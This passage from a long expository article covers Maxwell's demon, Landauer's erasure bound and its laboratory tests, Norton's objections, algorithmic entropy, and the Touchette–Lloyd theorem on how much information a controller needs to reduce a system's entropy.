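Sagawa and Ueda also analyse a continuous measurement, which is closer to steering something to a precise position. A particle sits in a spring-like trap, and thermal motion gives its position a variance S. The controller measures the position with an error of variance N, which gives it information I = ½ ln(1 + S/N). It then moves the centre of the trap to its best estimate of the position and stiffens the trap by a factor of 1 + S/N. This takes no work on average, because the increase in stiffness cancels the decrease in the particle's mean squared distance from the centre.

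If the typical measuring error is a tenth of the thermal spread, S/N is 100. The controller gains 2.3 nats of information, or 3.3 bits, and confines the particle to about a tenth of its former range. It can keep the particle there or slowly relax the trap and collect 2.3 kT of work. Each further halving of a small measuring error adds about one bit, equivalent to about kT ln 2 of energy, so the energy required rises with the logarithm of the precision.

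A poor controller can fall well short of this upper limit. *Nonequilibrium thermodynamics of feedback-control* (2026) tightens the limit by subtracting the part of the acquired information that cannot be used to extract work.

### How the memory divides the cost

The work that a controller extracts has to be set against the work that its memory needs. Sagawa and Ueda (2008), in *Minimal Energy Cost of Thermodynamic Information Processing*, found a minimum for each step:

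W_measure ≥ ΔF_memory − kT (H − I)

W_reset ≥ kT H − ΔF_memory.

H is the entropy of the recorded outcomes, and ΔF_memory is the average rise in the memory's free energy when it goes from blank to holding a record. When the two inequalities are added, both H and ΔF_memory cancel:

W_measure + W_reset ≥ kT I.

This matches the most that the information can earn, so the demon can't make a profit over a full cycle.

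How the required work is divided between measuring and resetting depends on how the memory is built. Landauer assumed that 0 and 1 have the same internal entropy, as they do in a box with equal halves. Sagawa and Ueda consider a box with unequal parts, in which the molecule has four-fifths of the volume when the memory holds 0, which is also the blank state, and one-fifth when it holds 1.

Suppose this memory holds a random bit. To reset it, the demon first moves the partition to the centre, which yields 0.22 kT of work on average. It then removes the partition and compresses the molecule into four-fifths of the box, which takes 0.22 kT, so the reset requires no net work on average. The earlier measurement did require work. Recording a 0 took none, but recording a 1 meant squeezing the molecule from four-fifths of the box into one-fifth, which took 1.39 kT. The average over the two outcomes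 is 0.69 kT, or kT ln 2. The measurement stored free energy in the memory, and the demon used that free energy for the reset.

In another design, from Sagawa and Ueda, the blank state is an undivided box. Here, too, the measurement has to compress the molecule, and resetting only requires removing the partition. The table gives the least average work for each design in units of kT. A negative number means the step can deliver work.

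| Memory | Measuring, no errors | Resetting, no errors | Measuring, 10% errors | Resetting, 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal halves, blank is the left half | 0 | 0.693 | −0.325 | 0.693 |
| Four-to-one split, blank is the larger part | 0.693 | 0 | 0.368 | 0 |
| Equal halves, blank is the undivided box | 0.693 | 0 | 0.368 | 0 |

The figure is negative because a measurement with errors makes the memory more random than the information requires. Part of the blank memory's order goes unused. A careful mechanism can turn this unused order into work, much as it could with an expanding gas, but an ordinary noisy sensor would waste it.

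Bennett is right that measurement can require no work and that resetting the memory then requires at least kT ln 2 of work per random bit, provided that the memory's states are alike. In other memories, measurement can require all the work. Only the total work for measuring and resetting has a minimum that holds for every design.

### Does forming an accurate belief take work?

In 2008 Yudkowsky applied this physics to rational belief. He argued that one system can't gain information about another without interacting with it and doing thermodynamic work, so a mind must do such work to form accurate beliefs. Bennett holds the opposite view, that destroying information requires work but acquiring it need not.

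Taken literally, Yudkowsky's claim is too strong. A blank memory with equal halves can record which side Szilard's molecule is on with no minimum work, and the resulting belief is perfectly accurate. If the demon then reverses the measurement before doing anything else, the whole process requires no work. The work requirement arises when the demon uses the information and then discards the record.

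The two still agree about complete cycles. Yudkowsky acknowledged that others assign the cost to erasing, and called the difference a matter of words and perspective. He pointed out that an instrument that never erases has to start in a prepared state and can't be reused. That prepared state is the blank memory that Bennett's demon needs. Both also treat knowledge as something physical that a brain or machine has to store.

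Yudkowsky gives the example of a glass of hot water whose every molecule has a known position and velocity. Setting quantum mechanics aside, he argued that someone with this knowledge could draw electricity from the water and leave ice behind. Baez puts the entropy of water at room temperature at 12.14 bits per molecule, so a 250-gram glass has about 10²⁶ bits. Under the Sagawa–Ueda limit, someone who knew all of them could extract at most 290 kilojoules of work, roughly what a one-kilowatt kettle uses in five minutes. The knowledge would also fill 10²⁶ bits of memory, and clearing that memory at the same temperature would use up all 290 kilojoules.

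The difference between Yudkowsky and Bennett matters for a machine with spare memory. Such a machine can postpone using energy to erase its records, and can avoid using it for any record it can undo. Having accurate beliefs doesn't by itself require the machine to spend energy steadily.

### Three ways to lower entropy

Daniel C, who has worked with Aram Ebtekar on the thermodynamics of computation, applies these accounts to optimization in general. When an agent steers part of the world toward a narrow target, the entropy of that part falls. Daniel C distinguishes three ways this can happen without total entropy falling, and the dial with a million positions can illustrate all three.

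The agent can release heat, as when it pushes a random dial to zero and sends about 20 bits of entropy into the surroundings.

The agent can instead move the entropy into its own memory. If it reads the dial and turns it back by the right number of steps, the dial loses 20 bits of entropy and the memory gains 20. Daniel C describes Maxwell's demon in this way. Two different histories can leave a molecule in the same place, so the demon's memory has to record which one occurred.

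The third way is to use up a correlation the agent already has. Suppose the agent read the dial yesterday and its memory still holds the position. Turning the dial to zero now lowers the dial's entropy by 20 bits and raises no entropy anywhere else. The total, H(agent) + H(dial) − I, stays the same because H(dial) and I both fall by 20 bits.

Filling the memory and using up a correlation are closely related. Measuring first and acting later splits the demon's operation into two steps, and only the measurement adds entropy to the memory. Whether or not the operation is split, the agent ends up with a 20-bit record that no longer matches the dial. Clearing that record takes at least 20 kT ln 2 of work, the same as pushing a random dial to zero. The operator who turned the dial without any minimum work had either done this work already or still had to do it.

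Steering uses up both free memory and correlations, and an agent needs a new measurement to replace a correlation it has used. An agent that keeps steering new systems with a finite memory must eventually export entropy, usually as heat.

### Records with a pattern

The minimum work needed to erase a record also depends on what the record contains. Erasing a million random bits takes at least a million times kT ln 2. That minimum doesn't apply if the record is the first million binary digits of π, because the agent could compute the same digits with a short program and doesn't need to treat them as random.

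Ebtekar and Hutter (2023), in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, describe how to clear such a record, following a method of Bennett's. The agent runs the program reversibly to produce a second copy of the record and a trace of the steps. It subtracts this copy from the original, which leaves the original blank. It then runs the program backwards, which removes the second copy and the trace. Because these steps are all reversible, they have no minimum energy requirement. Only the program remains, and if it is 1,000 bits long, clearing it takes at least 1,000 kT ln 2 of energy, a thousandth of the energy needed to erase the digits one by one.

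The *algorithmic entropy* of a state is, roughly, the length of the shortest program that describes it. Bennett proposed using this length as a physical entropy. Wojciech Zurek then defined the entropy of a partly measured system as the length of the shortest program for the measurement results plus the ordinary entropy of whatever remains unknown. Zurek also proved that, for states drawn from a known distribution, the average program length equals the ordinary entropy, apart from a constant. Ebtekar and Hutter build on a refinement by Péter Gács, which assigns an entropy to each state in a fixed coarse description of the system, whether or not anyone has measured it. (Despite its title, Baez and Stay (2010), in *Algorithmic Thermodynamics*, do something different, applying ideas such as temperature and pressure to collections of programs.)

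A demon can't break the second law by compressing its memory. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can be shortened by more than 10 bits, because there are too few short programs to describe the rest. A demon that sorts an ordinary gas will therefore almost always fill its memory with incompressible data. Ebtekar and Hutter prove a version of the second law in which algorithmic entropy can fall by chance, but the probability of a fall halves with each additional bit.

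No general method exists for finding the shortest program, either. An agent can search for shorter descriptions until it runs out of time, but it usually can't prove that it has found the shortest. Ebtekar and Hutter argue that a usable entropy must have this limitation. If a simple procedure could certify that a state had high entropy, a short program could search for such a state and print it. An agent could then use the same program to erase a copy of the state with almost no work, and entropy would have fallen.

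The algorithmic definition is attractive mainly because it seems to make entropy objective. Ordinary entropy is a property of a probability distribution, so it can change when someone's beliefs change. Daniel C finds this odd, since a demon's ability to sort a gas shouldn't depend on what an onlooker thinks is in its memory. Ebtekar and Hutter give the example of a robot that flips a hidden coin to decide whether to drain its battery. Afterward the robot can do either a full charge's worth of work or none, but averaging over the two cases gives about half a charge's worth. Algorithmic entropy gives the right answer for the battery's actual state.

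In this approach, an onlooker's knowledge matters only because it is physically stored in a brain or a device. If the onlooker learns what the demon's memory contains, the onlooker and the demon share information that they can use to clear the memory. This explains the apparent change in the demon's capacity without making entropy depend on opinion.

The claim to objectivity is conditional, because the length of the shortest program depends on which computer runs it, and someone has to choose the coarse description of the system's states. Ebtekar and Hutter also assume that the coarse states evolve without any memory of their past, and when real systems meet this condition, even approximately, is still an open problem. They argue that the choice of computer hardly matters for everyday objects. Even if translating between two computers took a program of 12 gibibytes, the two entropies for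 any object would differ by less than 10⁻¹² joules per kelvin. But 12 gibibytes is about 10¹¹ bits, so the ordinary calculation with probabilities remains the useful one for a memory as small as the one in Szilard's engine.

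## How well have experiments confirmed Landauer's principle, and who disputes it?

In experiments, slowly resetting a single bit takes about 0.7 kT of work on average, close to the Landauer bound of 0.693 kT. These figures leave out the energy used by the equipment that does the resetting. The omission matters in a long dispute over whether anyone has properly proved the bound and whether a real device could come close to it.

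### Resetting one bit in the laboratory

Nobody tested the principle for about fifty years, because the heat involved, 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, is too small to measure directly. Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, explain that tests became possible after physicists learned to calculate work and heat from a particle's recorded path and the forces acting on it, and to hold a microscopic particle in a force field they had designed.

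A group that included researchers in Lyon published the first test in 2012, and Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, give a fuller account of it. The memory was a silica bead in water, two micrometres across. A laser beam jumped between two spots about a micrometre apart, ten thousand times a second, so the bead could settle at either spot. The left spot stood for 0 and the right for 1. A reset to 0 went as follows:

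1. The laser starts at high power. The energy barrier between the spots is more than 8 kT, and the bead would take about 50 minutes to hop across by chance.
2. The laser dims over one second, which lowers the barrier to about 2.2 kT and the hopping time to about 10 seconds.
3. A motorised stage moves the water past the bead faster and faster, and the drag pushes the bead towards the left spot.
4. The push stops, and the laser returns to high power over one second.

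The heat released is the drag force multiplied by the distance the bead moves, added up along its path. The heat fell as the group pushed the bead more gently and for longer. Extrapolating to an infinitely slow reset gave 0.72 kT, with error bars of ±0.15 kT on the individual averages.

The agreement is good, but it depends on some of the group's choices. The averages include only the runs in which the bead ended up on the left, and the group chose the weakest force that succeeded at least 95% of the time. The bound is lower when a reset is unreliable, so counting every run would have changed the comparison. In one series with 80% success, the bound was only 0.19 kT and the average over all runs was 0.26 kT. The group also didn't measure the heat from lowering and raising the barrier, which was about a tenth of the bound in simulations. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*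 (2025) attributes the incomplete erasure to the experimenters' limited control over the shape of the trap.

Jun and colleagues got around this with a trap that existed only in software. Every 10 milliseconds, a camera photographed a fluorescent particle 200 nanometres across, a computer calculated the force a double well would exert at that position, and electrodes applied the force. With a barrier of 13 kT, the particle almost never hopped between wells by accident. To reset the bit, the computer lowered the barrier, tilted the wells to one side, raised the barrier and removed the tilt. The average work, extrapolated to infinitely slow cycles, was 0.71 ± 0.03 kT.

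They also ran a control in which the computer lowered and raised the barrier without any tilt. The particle could then end up in either well, so the number of possible states stayed at two. This took 0.05 ± 0.03 kT of work. The control is the most persuasive part of the experiment because it links the work of erasure to the merging of states and rules out moving the barrier as its source.

In both experiments, some individual resets took less than kT ln 2, and a few drew heat from the water. The bound applies to the average, so these resets don't conflict with it.

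Other memories give similar results. *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure* (Barros, Whitelam and colleagues, 2026) lists electrical circuits, nanomagnets and quantum systems among those tested since 2012. The memory used in that paper is a tiny vibrating cantilever in air, which had come within 1% of the bound in slow resets. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes an electrical counterpart to the no-tilt control, in which moving charge through a resistor without erasing known information dissipated much less than kT ln 2.

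*Experimentally probing Landauer's principle in the quantum many-body regime* (Aimet, Tajik and colleagues, 2024), which Nature Physics published in 2025, tests something broader and doesn't involve erasing a bit or measuring kT ln 2. The group cooled two parallel clouds of rubidium atoms until the atoms behaved as a quantum field, then cut the link between the clouds within about 2 milliseconds and followed the field for up to 65 milliseconds. Each measurement destroyed the clouds, so the group repeated the experiment many times and reconstructed the state from the interference patterns.

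They then divided the field into two stretches, treating one as the system and the other as its environment. In units where k is 1, the principle becomes an equation:

(energy gained by environment)/T + ΔS_system = ΔI + ΔD.

I is the mutual information between the two stretches, and D is the environment's distance from equilibrium, measured by relative entropy. The measured terms agreed with theory over time and as the dividing line moved. Most of the change was in entropy and correlations, and little energy crossed the line. The experiment therefore supports the accounting behind Landauer's principle in a complicated quantum system, but it adds little to the evidence for the heat released by a reset.

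### Turning information into free energy

The first laboratory version of Szilard's engine came two years before the first erasure test. In *Information heat engine*, Toyabe, Sagawa and colleagues (2010) pinned two joined plastic beads to a glass surface so that the pair could only rotate. Electric fields gave the pair an energy landscape like a spiral staircase, with steps small enough for thermal motion to carry it up or down, though it drifted down when left alone.

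Every 44 milliseconds, a camera and computer checked the particle's angle. If a chance movement had taken the particle into a chosen region partway up, the computer shifted the energy landscape so that the particle would settle one step higher. Otherwise the computer did nothing. The particle climbed the staircase when the computer reacted within 1.1 milliseconds, but went down on average when the computer reacted too late, because the particle had already slipped back.

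The particle was in the chosen region in 5.9% of checks, so each check supplied 0.22 nats of information, or about a third of a bit. The particle gained 0.062 kT more free energy per cycle than the work done on it. The information could have supplied at most 0.22 kT, so the efficiency was 28%. Reaching 100% would require changes slow enough to be reversible, but this machine switched suddenly.

The experiment confirms that information can replace work in raising a system's free energy. The camera and computer that acted as the demon used much more energy than the particle gained, and the 28% excludes that energy. Toyabe and colleagues suggest the method could still help deliver energy to nanomachines that are hard to drive directly.

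### A reset that seems to beat the bound

Dago and Bellon (2026), in *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath*, reset a bit for about 0.54 kT, 22% below the bound. Their memory is also a vibrating cantilever. A controller creates two wells by pulling the cantilever left when it is left of centre and right when it is right of centre.

The controller reduces the work by switching late. After the cantilever crosses the centre, the controller keeps pulling it back until it has gone further by about a sixth of its typical thermal movement. Over this extra distance, the cantilever converts some of its kinetic energy into potential energy. When the controller switches, the cantilever is closer to the middle of its new well, so the stored energy passes to the control system. Each crossing therefore cools the cantilever a little. During the reset it behaves as though its surroundings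 were colder than the room, and kT ln 2 is smaller at a lower temperature. Switching early has the opposite effect, and raised the measured work to about 0.89 kT.

The derivation of the bound assumes that only the memory and an equilibrium heat bath are involved, but this experiment also involves a controller. Between the two switching points, the cantilever's position doesn't determine which way the controller should pull. The controller therefore has to store which side the cantilever came from, and that record is also information that must eventually be erased.

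Dago and Bellon illustrate this with an extreme delay, in which the cantilever would stay in its original well until the controller replaced both wells with one. The measured work would be zero, but the controller would have held a complete copy of the bit, and erasing that copy would take exactly kT ln 2. They don't measure the controller's share for the delay they used. The second law gives a strong reason to expect that this share makes up the difference, and the electronics certainly used far more than the 6 × 10⁻²² joules saved.

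### Does the principle assume the second law?

Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, is the best-known critic of Landauer's principle. He and the philosopher John Earman devised the demon with two reversible routines, and Bennett showed that it merges two histories. Their more lasting objection is to the logic of using Landauer's principle against demons at all.

If a defender of the second law assumes that Maxwell's demon obeys it, the demon fails by assumption and Landauer's principle is unnecessary. If the defender doesn't assume this, a version of the principle derived from the second law can't be used against the demon. Bennett considers this the objection with the most merit. He accepts that the principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law, but thinks it still helps to explain why a particular demon fails.

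In 2007, James Ladyman and three colleagues published a proof of Landauer's principle. Myrvold (2020), in *Shakin' All Over*, explains that the proof uses a version of Szilard's cycle in which the device to be reset serves as the demon's memory. If the reset released less heat than the principle requires, the cycle would turn heat into work on average, so Ladyman and his colleagues conclude that the reset must release at least that much. The proof works only for someone who already accepts the disputed assumption that no cycle can turn heat into work on average.

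Myrvold removes that assumption by proving the statistical second law from mechanics. The proof relies on the same kind of assumptions about heat baths and the laws of motion as Reeb and Wolf's derivation. This seems a good answer to the charge of circularity, although a sceptic could still ask why real surroundings should satisfy the assumptions about heat baths.

### Is an unknown bit like a spread-out gas?

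Norton also argues that the usual derivation confuses two physical situations. A molecule trapped on an unknown side of a partition has the same probability distribution as a molecule that can roam the whole box, even though the trapped molecule can never cross to the other side. If the two had the same entropy, Norton argues, nothing would drive the gas to spread out when someone removes the partition. He therefore gives a bit in an unknown state only the average entropy of its two possible states, with nothing added for not knowing which one it is in.

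*Critical Remarks on Landauer's principle of erasure-dissipation* (2014) raises a similar objection about computer memory. It argues that a stored bit can validly be treated as random only after enough time has passed for thermal noise to scramble it.

Bennett's and Norton's accounts both predict kT ln 2 of heat when someone resets an evenly random bit by removing the partition and slowly compressing the gas. Bennett holds that the bit already had one bit of entropy, which the compression moves into the surroundings, while Norton holds that removing the partition creates that entropy. The 2012 experiment can't distinguish between the two accounts, because Bérut and colleagues always knew where the bead started. They used equal numbers of starts from each side and the same procedure for both, which is all either account requires.

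Myrvold's version of the bound avoids the argument about ignorance, because it contains no probabilities for the bit. Let δ₀ and δ₁ be the entropy that a reset produces when the bit starts as 0 and as 1, beyond what an ideal reverse process could recover. Then

e^(−δ₀/k) + e^(−δ₁/k) ≤ 1.

If δ₀ and δ₁ are equal, each is at least k ln 2. A designer can reduce one below k ln 2 only by raising the other above it. For example, if δ₀ is 0.105k, δ₁ must be at least 2.303k.

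This trade-off also helps with the switch that is on nine times in ten, for which Norton knew of no procedure that releases less than kT ln 2. Myrvold describes a particle in a partitioned box with an adjustable electric field. The operator slowly raises the field until a free particle would be on the likelier side nine times in ten, removes the partition, slowly turns the field off, and then compresses the particle into the chosen half. The steps are the same wherever the particle started, and the heat averages 0.33 kT, the standard minimum. A particle that started on the likelier side releases 0.105 kT, and one that started on the other side releases 2.303 kT. Norton could object that this difference in heat leaves a trace of the original state, so the erasure isn't complete, but total energy use over many resets depends only on the average.

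### Do fluctuations rule out reversible steps?

Norton's most serious objection is that nobody could get close to the bound, because molecular processes can run backwards by chance. If a process creates entropy ΔS, the odds that it is in its final state rather than back at the start are e^(ΔS/k) to one. Creating only k ln 2 gives odds of two to one, which is useless for a memory. Odds of twenty to one require about 3k, and odds of a million to one require about 14k. Norton concludes that suppressing fluctuations creates much more entropy than merging states does, and that proofs of Landauer's principle go wrong by neglecting fluctuations. *Energy Requirement of Control* (2011) uses Norton's earlier work to argue against computing without dissipation.

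Earman and Norton also accuse Bennett of inconsistency. In a passage quoted in the thesis *Information and Entropy in Quantum Theory*, they say that he treats a memory as subject to thermal motion during erasure but ignores the thermal motion of the device that measures the molecule. The thesis is sympathetic to their general approach but says they misunderstand Bennett's solution.

Bennett replies with models of machines whose dissipation per step approaches zero as they run more slowly. He also points to the copying of DNA into RNA, which cells carry out through reactions that are reversible in practice. Ladyman and Katie Robertson argued in 2014 that Norton had not established the impossibility result, though they acknowledged a concern about assuming negligible dissipation at molecular scale.

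Myrvold replies that fluctuations are distinct from average dissipation. In the electric-field example, the heat released can vary widely between runs, but the operator can bring its average as close to the reversible value as desired by running the process slowly enough. Random variation in the field doesn't prevent this if it is independent of the particle. Myrvold does agree with Norton that if every available process dissipated far more than the Landauer bound, merging states would not have to add to the dissipation.

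The two sides draw the boundary of the system in different places. Myrvold treats the field as set from outside and leaves out the machinery that produces it, while Norton considers a complete, isolated system that has to drive itself forward. The experiments draw the boundary where Myrvold does. In the control by Jun and colleagues, raising and lowering a 13 kT barrier took only 0.05 kT. This is strong evidence that steps at this scale can be almost reversible for the particle and the water around it. The control did not measure the minimum for the camera, the computer and the electrodes, so Norton's wider claim remains untested.

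In 2014, *Critical Remarks on Landauer's principle of erasure-dissipation* complained that supporters and critics weren't talking to each other. That has changed at least for Myrvold and Norton. Myrvold's paper acknowledges discussions with Norton, and Norton thanks Myrvold in his 2025 paper.

### What this means for steering

Norton's objections don't provide a way to steer systems with little heat. Norton also doesn't believe that Maxwell's demon could work, and has a separate argument against it that doesn't mention information. For the evenly random dial, Norton's minimum heat is no lower than the standard one. A reset that leaves a trace in the environment can avoid that minimum, but it only moves the uncertainty elsewhere, as in the swap between the particle and the atom.

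If Norton is right about fluctuations, real processes must dissipate more energy than Landauer's bound requires. The difference is clearest for a dial in a known position. On the standard account, turning it to zero need not dissipate any energy, but on Norton's account the turn must create enough entropy to make it unlikely to reverse. Odds of a million to one against reversal would require dissipating about 14 kT, or 5.7 × 10⁻²⁰ joules at 300 K. This amount depends on how reliable the turn has to be, and it would be the same whether the dial had ten positions or a million.

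It would also matter less for larger machines. Norton's formula applies to a process as a whole, so if one mechanism turned a billion dials together, 14 kT could in principle be enough to drive them all forward.

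## How much must a controller know to hit a narrower target?

Touchette and Lloyd proved that, for feedback controllers in general, each bit of information about a system lets the controller lower the system's entropy by at most one bit more than blind control could.

### The theorem and its proof

Let X be the state of the system before the controller acts, A the action and X′ the state afterwards. The fall in entropy is ΔH = H(X) − H(X′), and the theorem is

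ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind,max + I(X;A).

The first term on the right, the blind baseline, is the largest fall that any blind policy can produce from any starting distribution. The second is the mutual information between the starting state and the action. It measures how much the controller's choices depend on what it has observed, so information that a sensor gathers but the controller ignores doesn't add to it.

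The first proof that Touchette and Lloyd published relied on the conservation of entropy in a closed system. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, later gave a proof that needs only probability theory. It starts by looking at just the occasions on which the controller takes one particular action, a. Only some starting states lead to that action, so on those occasions X has a distribution of its own, p(x|a). A blind controller that always took action a would do exactly the same thing to a system that started in that distribution. The baseline covers every starting distribution, including this one, so

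H(X|a) − H(X′|a) ≤ ΔH_blind,max.

The same holds for every action, and therefore on average:

H(X|A) − H(X′|A) ≤ ΔH_blind,max,

where H(X|A) is the average entropy that X still has for someone who knows the action. Knowing the action can't make the final state more uncertain on average, so H(X′) is at least H(X′|A). Combining the two gives

ΔH ≤ H(X) − H(X|A) + ΔH_blind,max,

and H(X) − H(X|A) is another way of writing I(X;A), which completes the proof.

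Earplugs and noise-cancelling headphones illustrate the two terms. Earplugs and the headphones' padding reduce noise without measuring it, so their whole effect belongs to the blind baseline. The headphones also have microphones that pick up the incoming sound so that the speakers can play an inverted copy of it. Any noise reduction beyond what a blind device could achieve requires information about the sound.

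The theorem is simple to apply when the task is to position an object precisely. Suppose a carriage is equally likely to be anywhere on a one-metre rail, and the controller can only shift it by a chosen distance. A shift moves the range of possible positions without narrowing it, so the blind baseline is zero. A sensor that divides the rail into a thousand cells, each a millimetre wide, supplies about 10 bits. The controller then shifts the carriage by the distance from the middle of its cell to the target, and the carriage always ends up in the same one-millimetre interval. The controller needs one more bit each time that interval is halved.

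Touchette and Lloyd analyse this controller and one with a noisy sensor, which can waste information. If the carriage's position and the sensor's error follow bell curves of equal width, the reading carries half a bit of information about the position. A controller that moves the carriage by the whole indicated distance leaves the uncertainty unchanged, because it replaces the original spread with an equally large error. Moving the carriage by half that distance reduces the uncertainty by the full half bit.

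### Guessing a five-bit string

A guessing game shows how loose the limit can be. A computer picks one of the 32 five-bit strings at random, and a player enters a five-bit string, trying to make the computer's output as predictable as possible. If the two strings match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the string it picked.

A player who has seen none of the digits can enter 11111, which matches one time in 32. With this strategy, the output is 00000 twice as often as before and never 11111, which lowers its entropy from 5 bits to 4.94. A player who has seen the first few digits can copy them and fill in the rest with 1s. The table gives the results in bits.

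| Digits seen | Entropy of output | Fall in entropy | Limit set by the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 3 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 4 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

*Proof Explained*, an online exposition of the theorem, explains why the limit in the first row is 1 bit even though the blind player removes only 0.06. The baseline has to allow for a starting distribution in which the computer chooses only between 00000 and 11111. A player who always entered 11111 would then always get 00000, removing a full bit without seeing anything.

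The first digit lowers the entropy by only 0.09 bits, and the fifth by 2.83. So an extra bit of information can lower the entropy by much more than one bit. The theorem limits the total reduction, and here the early digits achieve little because the player still rarely finds a match. Information also doesn't guarantee success. A player who saw all five digits and entered the opposite of each would never match the computer's string, and the output would stay completely random.

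The theorem can also be used to test whether a controller is using information. Someone who saw entropy fall by 2.17 bits in this game could conclude that the player had used at least 1.17 bits, though the true figure is 4. *Proof Explained* gets a tighter bound by changing the starting distribution. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, the same player reduces the entropy from 4 bits to zero, and so must have used at least 3 bits.

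### Why the baseline covers every starting distribution

The theorem would be false if it compared the controller with a blind one that faces the same starting distribution, although that comparison would be more natural. *Proof Explained* demonstrates this with a harsher version of the game, in which a match still produces 00000 but a wrong entry makes the computer output one of the other 31 strings at random.

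Suppose the computer chooses between two strings with equal probability. A player who knows which one it chose always gets 00000, so one bit of information lowers the entropy from 1 bit to 0. A player who doesn't know can do no better than enter one of the two. Half the time this fails and scatters the output over 31 strings, so the entropy rises from 1 bit to 3.48. The final entropy is therefore 3.48 bits lower with the one bit of information than without it.

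The theorem still holds because its baseline, the most that blind control could reduce the entropy from any starting distribution, is zero in this game. If the computer's string were certain, for example, a blind player could enter it every time, and the entropy would stay at zero. The informed player lowers the entropy by 1 bit, which equals the baseline plus the one bit of information. The short version of the theorem, one extra bit of entropy reduction for each bit of information, is easy to misread because "extra" means beyond this baseline.

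### Fifty bits that control a million

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, conjectured that observing n more bits allows at most n more bits of optimization.

Wentworth measured optimization by how well a system can produce whichever outcome it is asked for. The system is given a random goal and acts on it, and its score is the number of bits an onlooker could learn about the goal from the outcome. Suppose the outcome is 1 when the action differs from a hidden random bit, and 0 otherwise. A system that can't see the hidden bit can't steer the outcome and scores zero, while one that can see it can produce either outcome on demand and scores 1 bit, as the conjecture allows.

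A password-protected channel shows that the conjecture is false. Such a channel could carry a million-bit message if the sender also supplied the right 50-bit password, and otherwise the receiver would get only zeros. A sender who guesses the password is right about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, so the channel carries about a billionth of a bit on average. A sender who knows it can transmit all million bits, so 50 bits of knowledge allow a million bits of optimization, or 20,000 for each bit of the password.

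This is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd's theorem. Suppose the lock guards a million memory cells with random contents. The right password replaces the contents with the sender's message, and a wrong one leaves them alone. Someone who knows the password lowers the entropy of the cells by a million bits while using only 50 bits of information about the system's state. But the blind baseline includes starting distributions in which the password is certain and only the cells are random. A blind sender who always types that password then also removes a million bits. The baseline is therefore at least a million bits, and the theorem permits a fall of at least 1,000,050 bits.

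The person with the password and the lock's machinery also have separate energy requirements. The lock's power supply must provide at least 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules at 300 K to overwrite a million random cells, because overwriting merges all their possible contents into one message. The sender may only have to clear a 50-bit record of the password, which takes at least 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. The sender also has to hold the message, but like the number on the licence-plate press, it describes the target and involves no measurement. So the number of bits a controller knows can be a very poor guide to the energy its action uses elsewhere.

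### What such leverage requires

A single piece of knowledge can have large physical effects even where no password is involved. One participant in the discussion of Wentworth's question pointed out that knowing the right catalyst for the Haber process, which makes ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen, is enough to produce huge amounts of fertiliser and explosives.

*One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr s, 2023) examines what must be true of a world for a little knowledge to have such large effects. It models the world as a string of bits and the laws of nature as a sequence of reversible operations on that string. Reversible operations can't erase anything, so a lock can't overwrite its target and must instead swap the message with the target's old contents.

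Such a world can still contain locks, and dr s concludes that there is no upper limit to what one observed bit can unlock. But the simplest lock built from three-bit operations also needs two "fuel" bits, one set to 0 and the other to 1. After the lock has worked, these bits are effectively random, so it can't rely on them again. They serve the same purpose as the blank memory of Maxwell's demon.

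The user must also know how the lock works, which can take far more information than the password. By dr s's count, each bit that the lock controls takes four addresses to specify. In a world of 2³⁰ bits, about a billion, each address is 30 bits long, so listing a million controlled bits takes 120 million bits. A full list like this always takes more bits than the optimization it makes possible. If the controlled bits are adjacent, however, the user can replace the list with an instruction to repeat one operation a million times, which takes about 140 bits. Real laws of nature are regular in this way, which is why knowing them helps a controller so much.

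One reader objected that a player who steals a rich account in an online game gains power from everything they already know about the game, not just from the account details. dr s largely agreed, but doubted that this could become a strict theorem, because a thief can use the account without knowing any of the game's source code.

In the Touchette–Lloyd theorem, I(X;A) measures information about the current state and treats the rules as given. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, measure information about the rules. They assume a world with n states and m actions in which every possible set of rules is equally likely at first. A fixed policy that is optimal for some reward that isn't the same everywhere then provides exactly n log₂ m bits of information about which rules hold. With 32 states and 32 actions,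 that is 160 bits, compared with at most 5 bits about the current state.

A user who doesn't know all the rules also gradually loses knowledge of the state. In dr s's model, each unknown operation may scramble a bit that the user was relying on, so the number of reliable bits decays exponentially. If a tenth of the operations are unknown, half the reliable bits are lost after about seven times as many operations as there are bits in the world.

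The catalyst and the password therefore both have large effects only where the means already exist, whether that is a factory supplied with hydrogen or a powered lock. dr s leaves open whether natural laws often produce lock-like arrangements without a designer.

### Closeness to a goal

The blind baseline keeps the password example from contradicting the theorem, but it also makes the theorem weak. The baseline includes any fall in entropy that some action could produce from some starting distribution, even if nobody would want the result. Entropy measures only how predictable an outcome is, so a controller that reliably misses the target can lower entropy as much as one that reliably hits it.

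*Proof Explained* lists a version for expected utility as an open problem. One obstacle, as readers of the exposition pointed out, is that a baseline covering every starting distribution could always be set by the most favourable one, so no controller could beat it, however much the controller knew.

A 2026 result from Dovetail's research fellowship avoids this problem by changing both the measure of success and the baseline. The controller aims at a *goal distribution* over outcomes, and its loss is the relative entropy D(goal‖outcome), averaged over the starting states. If the goal is to succeed with certainty, the loss from a given starting state is log₂(1/s), where s is the probability of success from that state. The baseline, L_blind, is the smallest loss that a blind policy can achieve from the actual starting distribution.

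The improvement over this baseline is at most I(X;A) plus a correction. The correction disappears if the controller meets the goal exactly, and then

I(X;A) ≥ L_blind.

The proof of this case compares the controller with a second one that takes each action just as often, but at random and without looking at the state. The average relative entropy between the two controllers' choices is I(X;A). Since the controllers affect the outcome only through their actions, the relative entropy between their outcomes can't be larger than this. The first controller's outcomes match the goal, so the random controller's loss is at most I(X;A). The best blind controller does at least as well as the random one, so its loss is also at most I(X;A).

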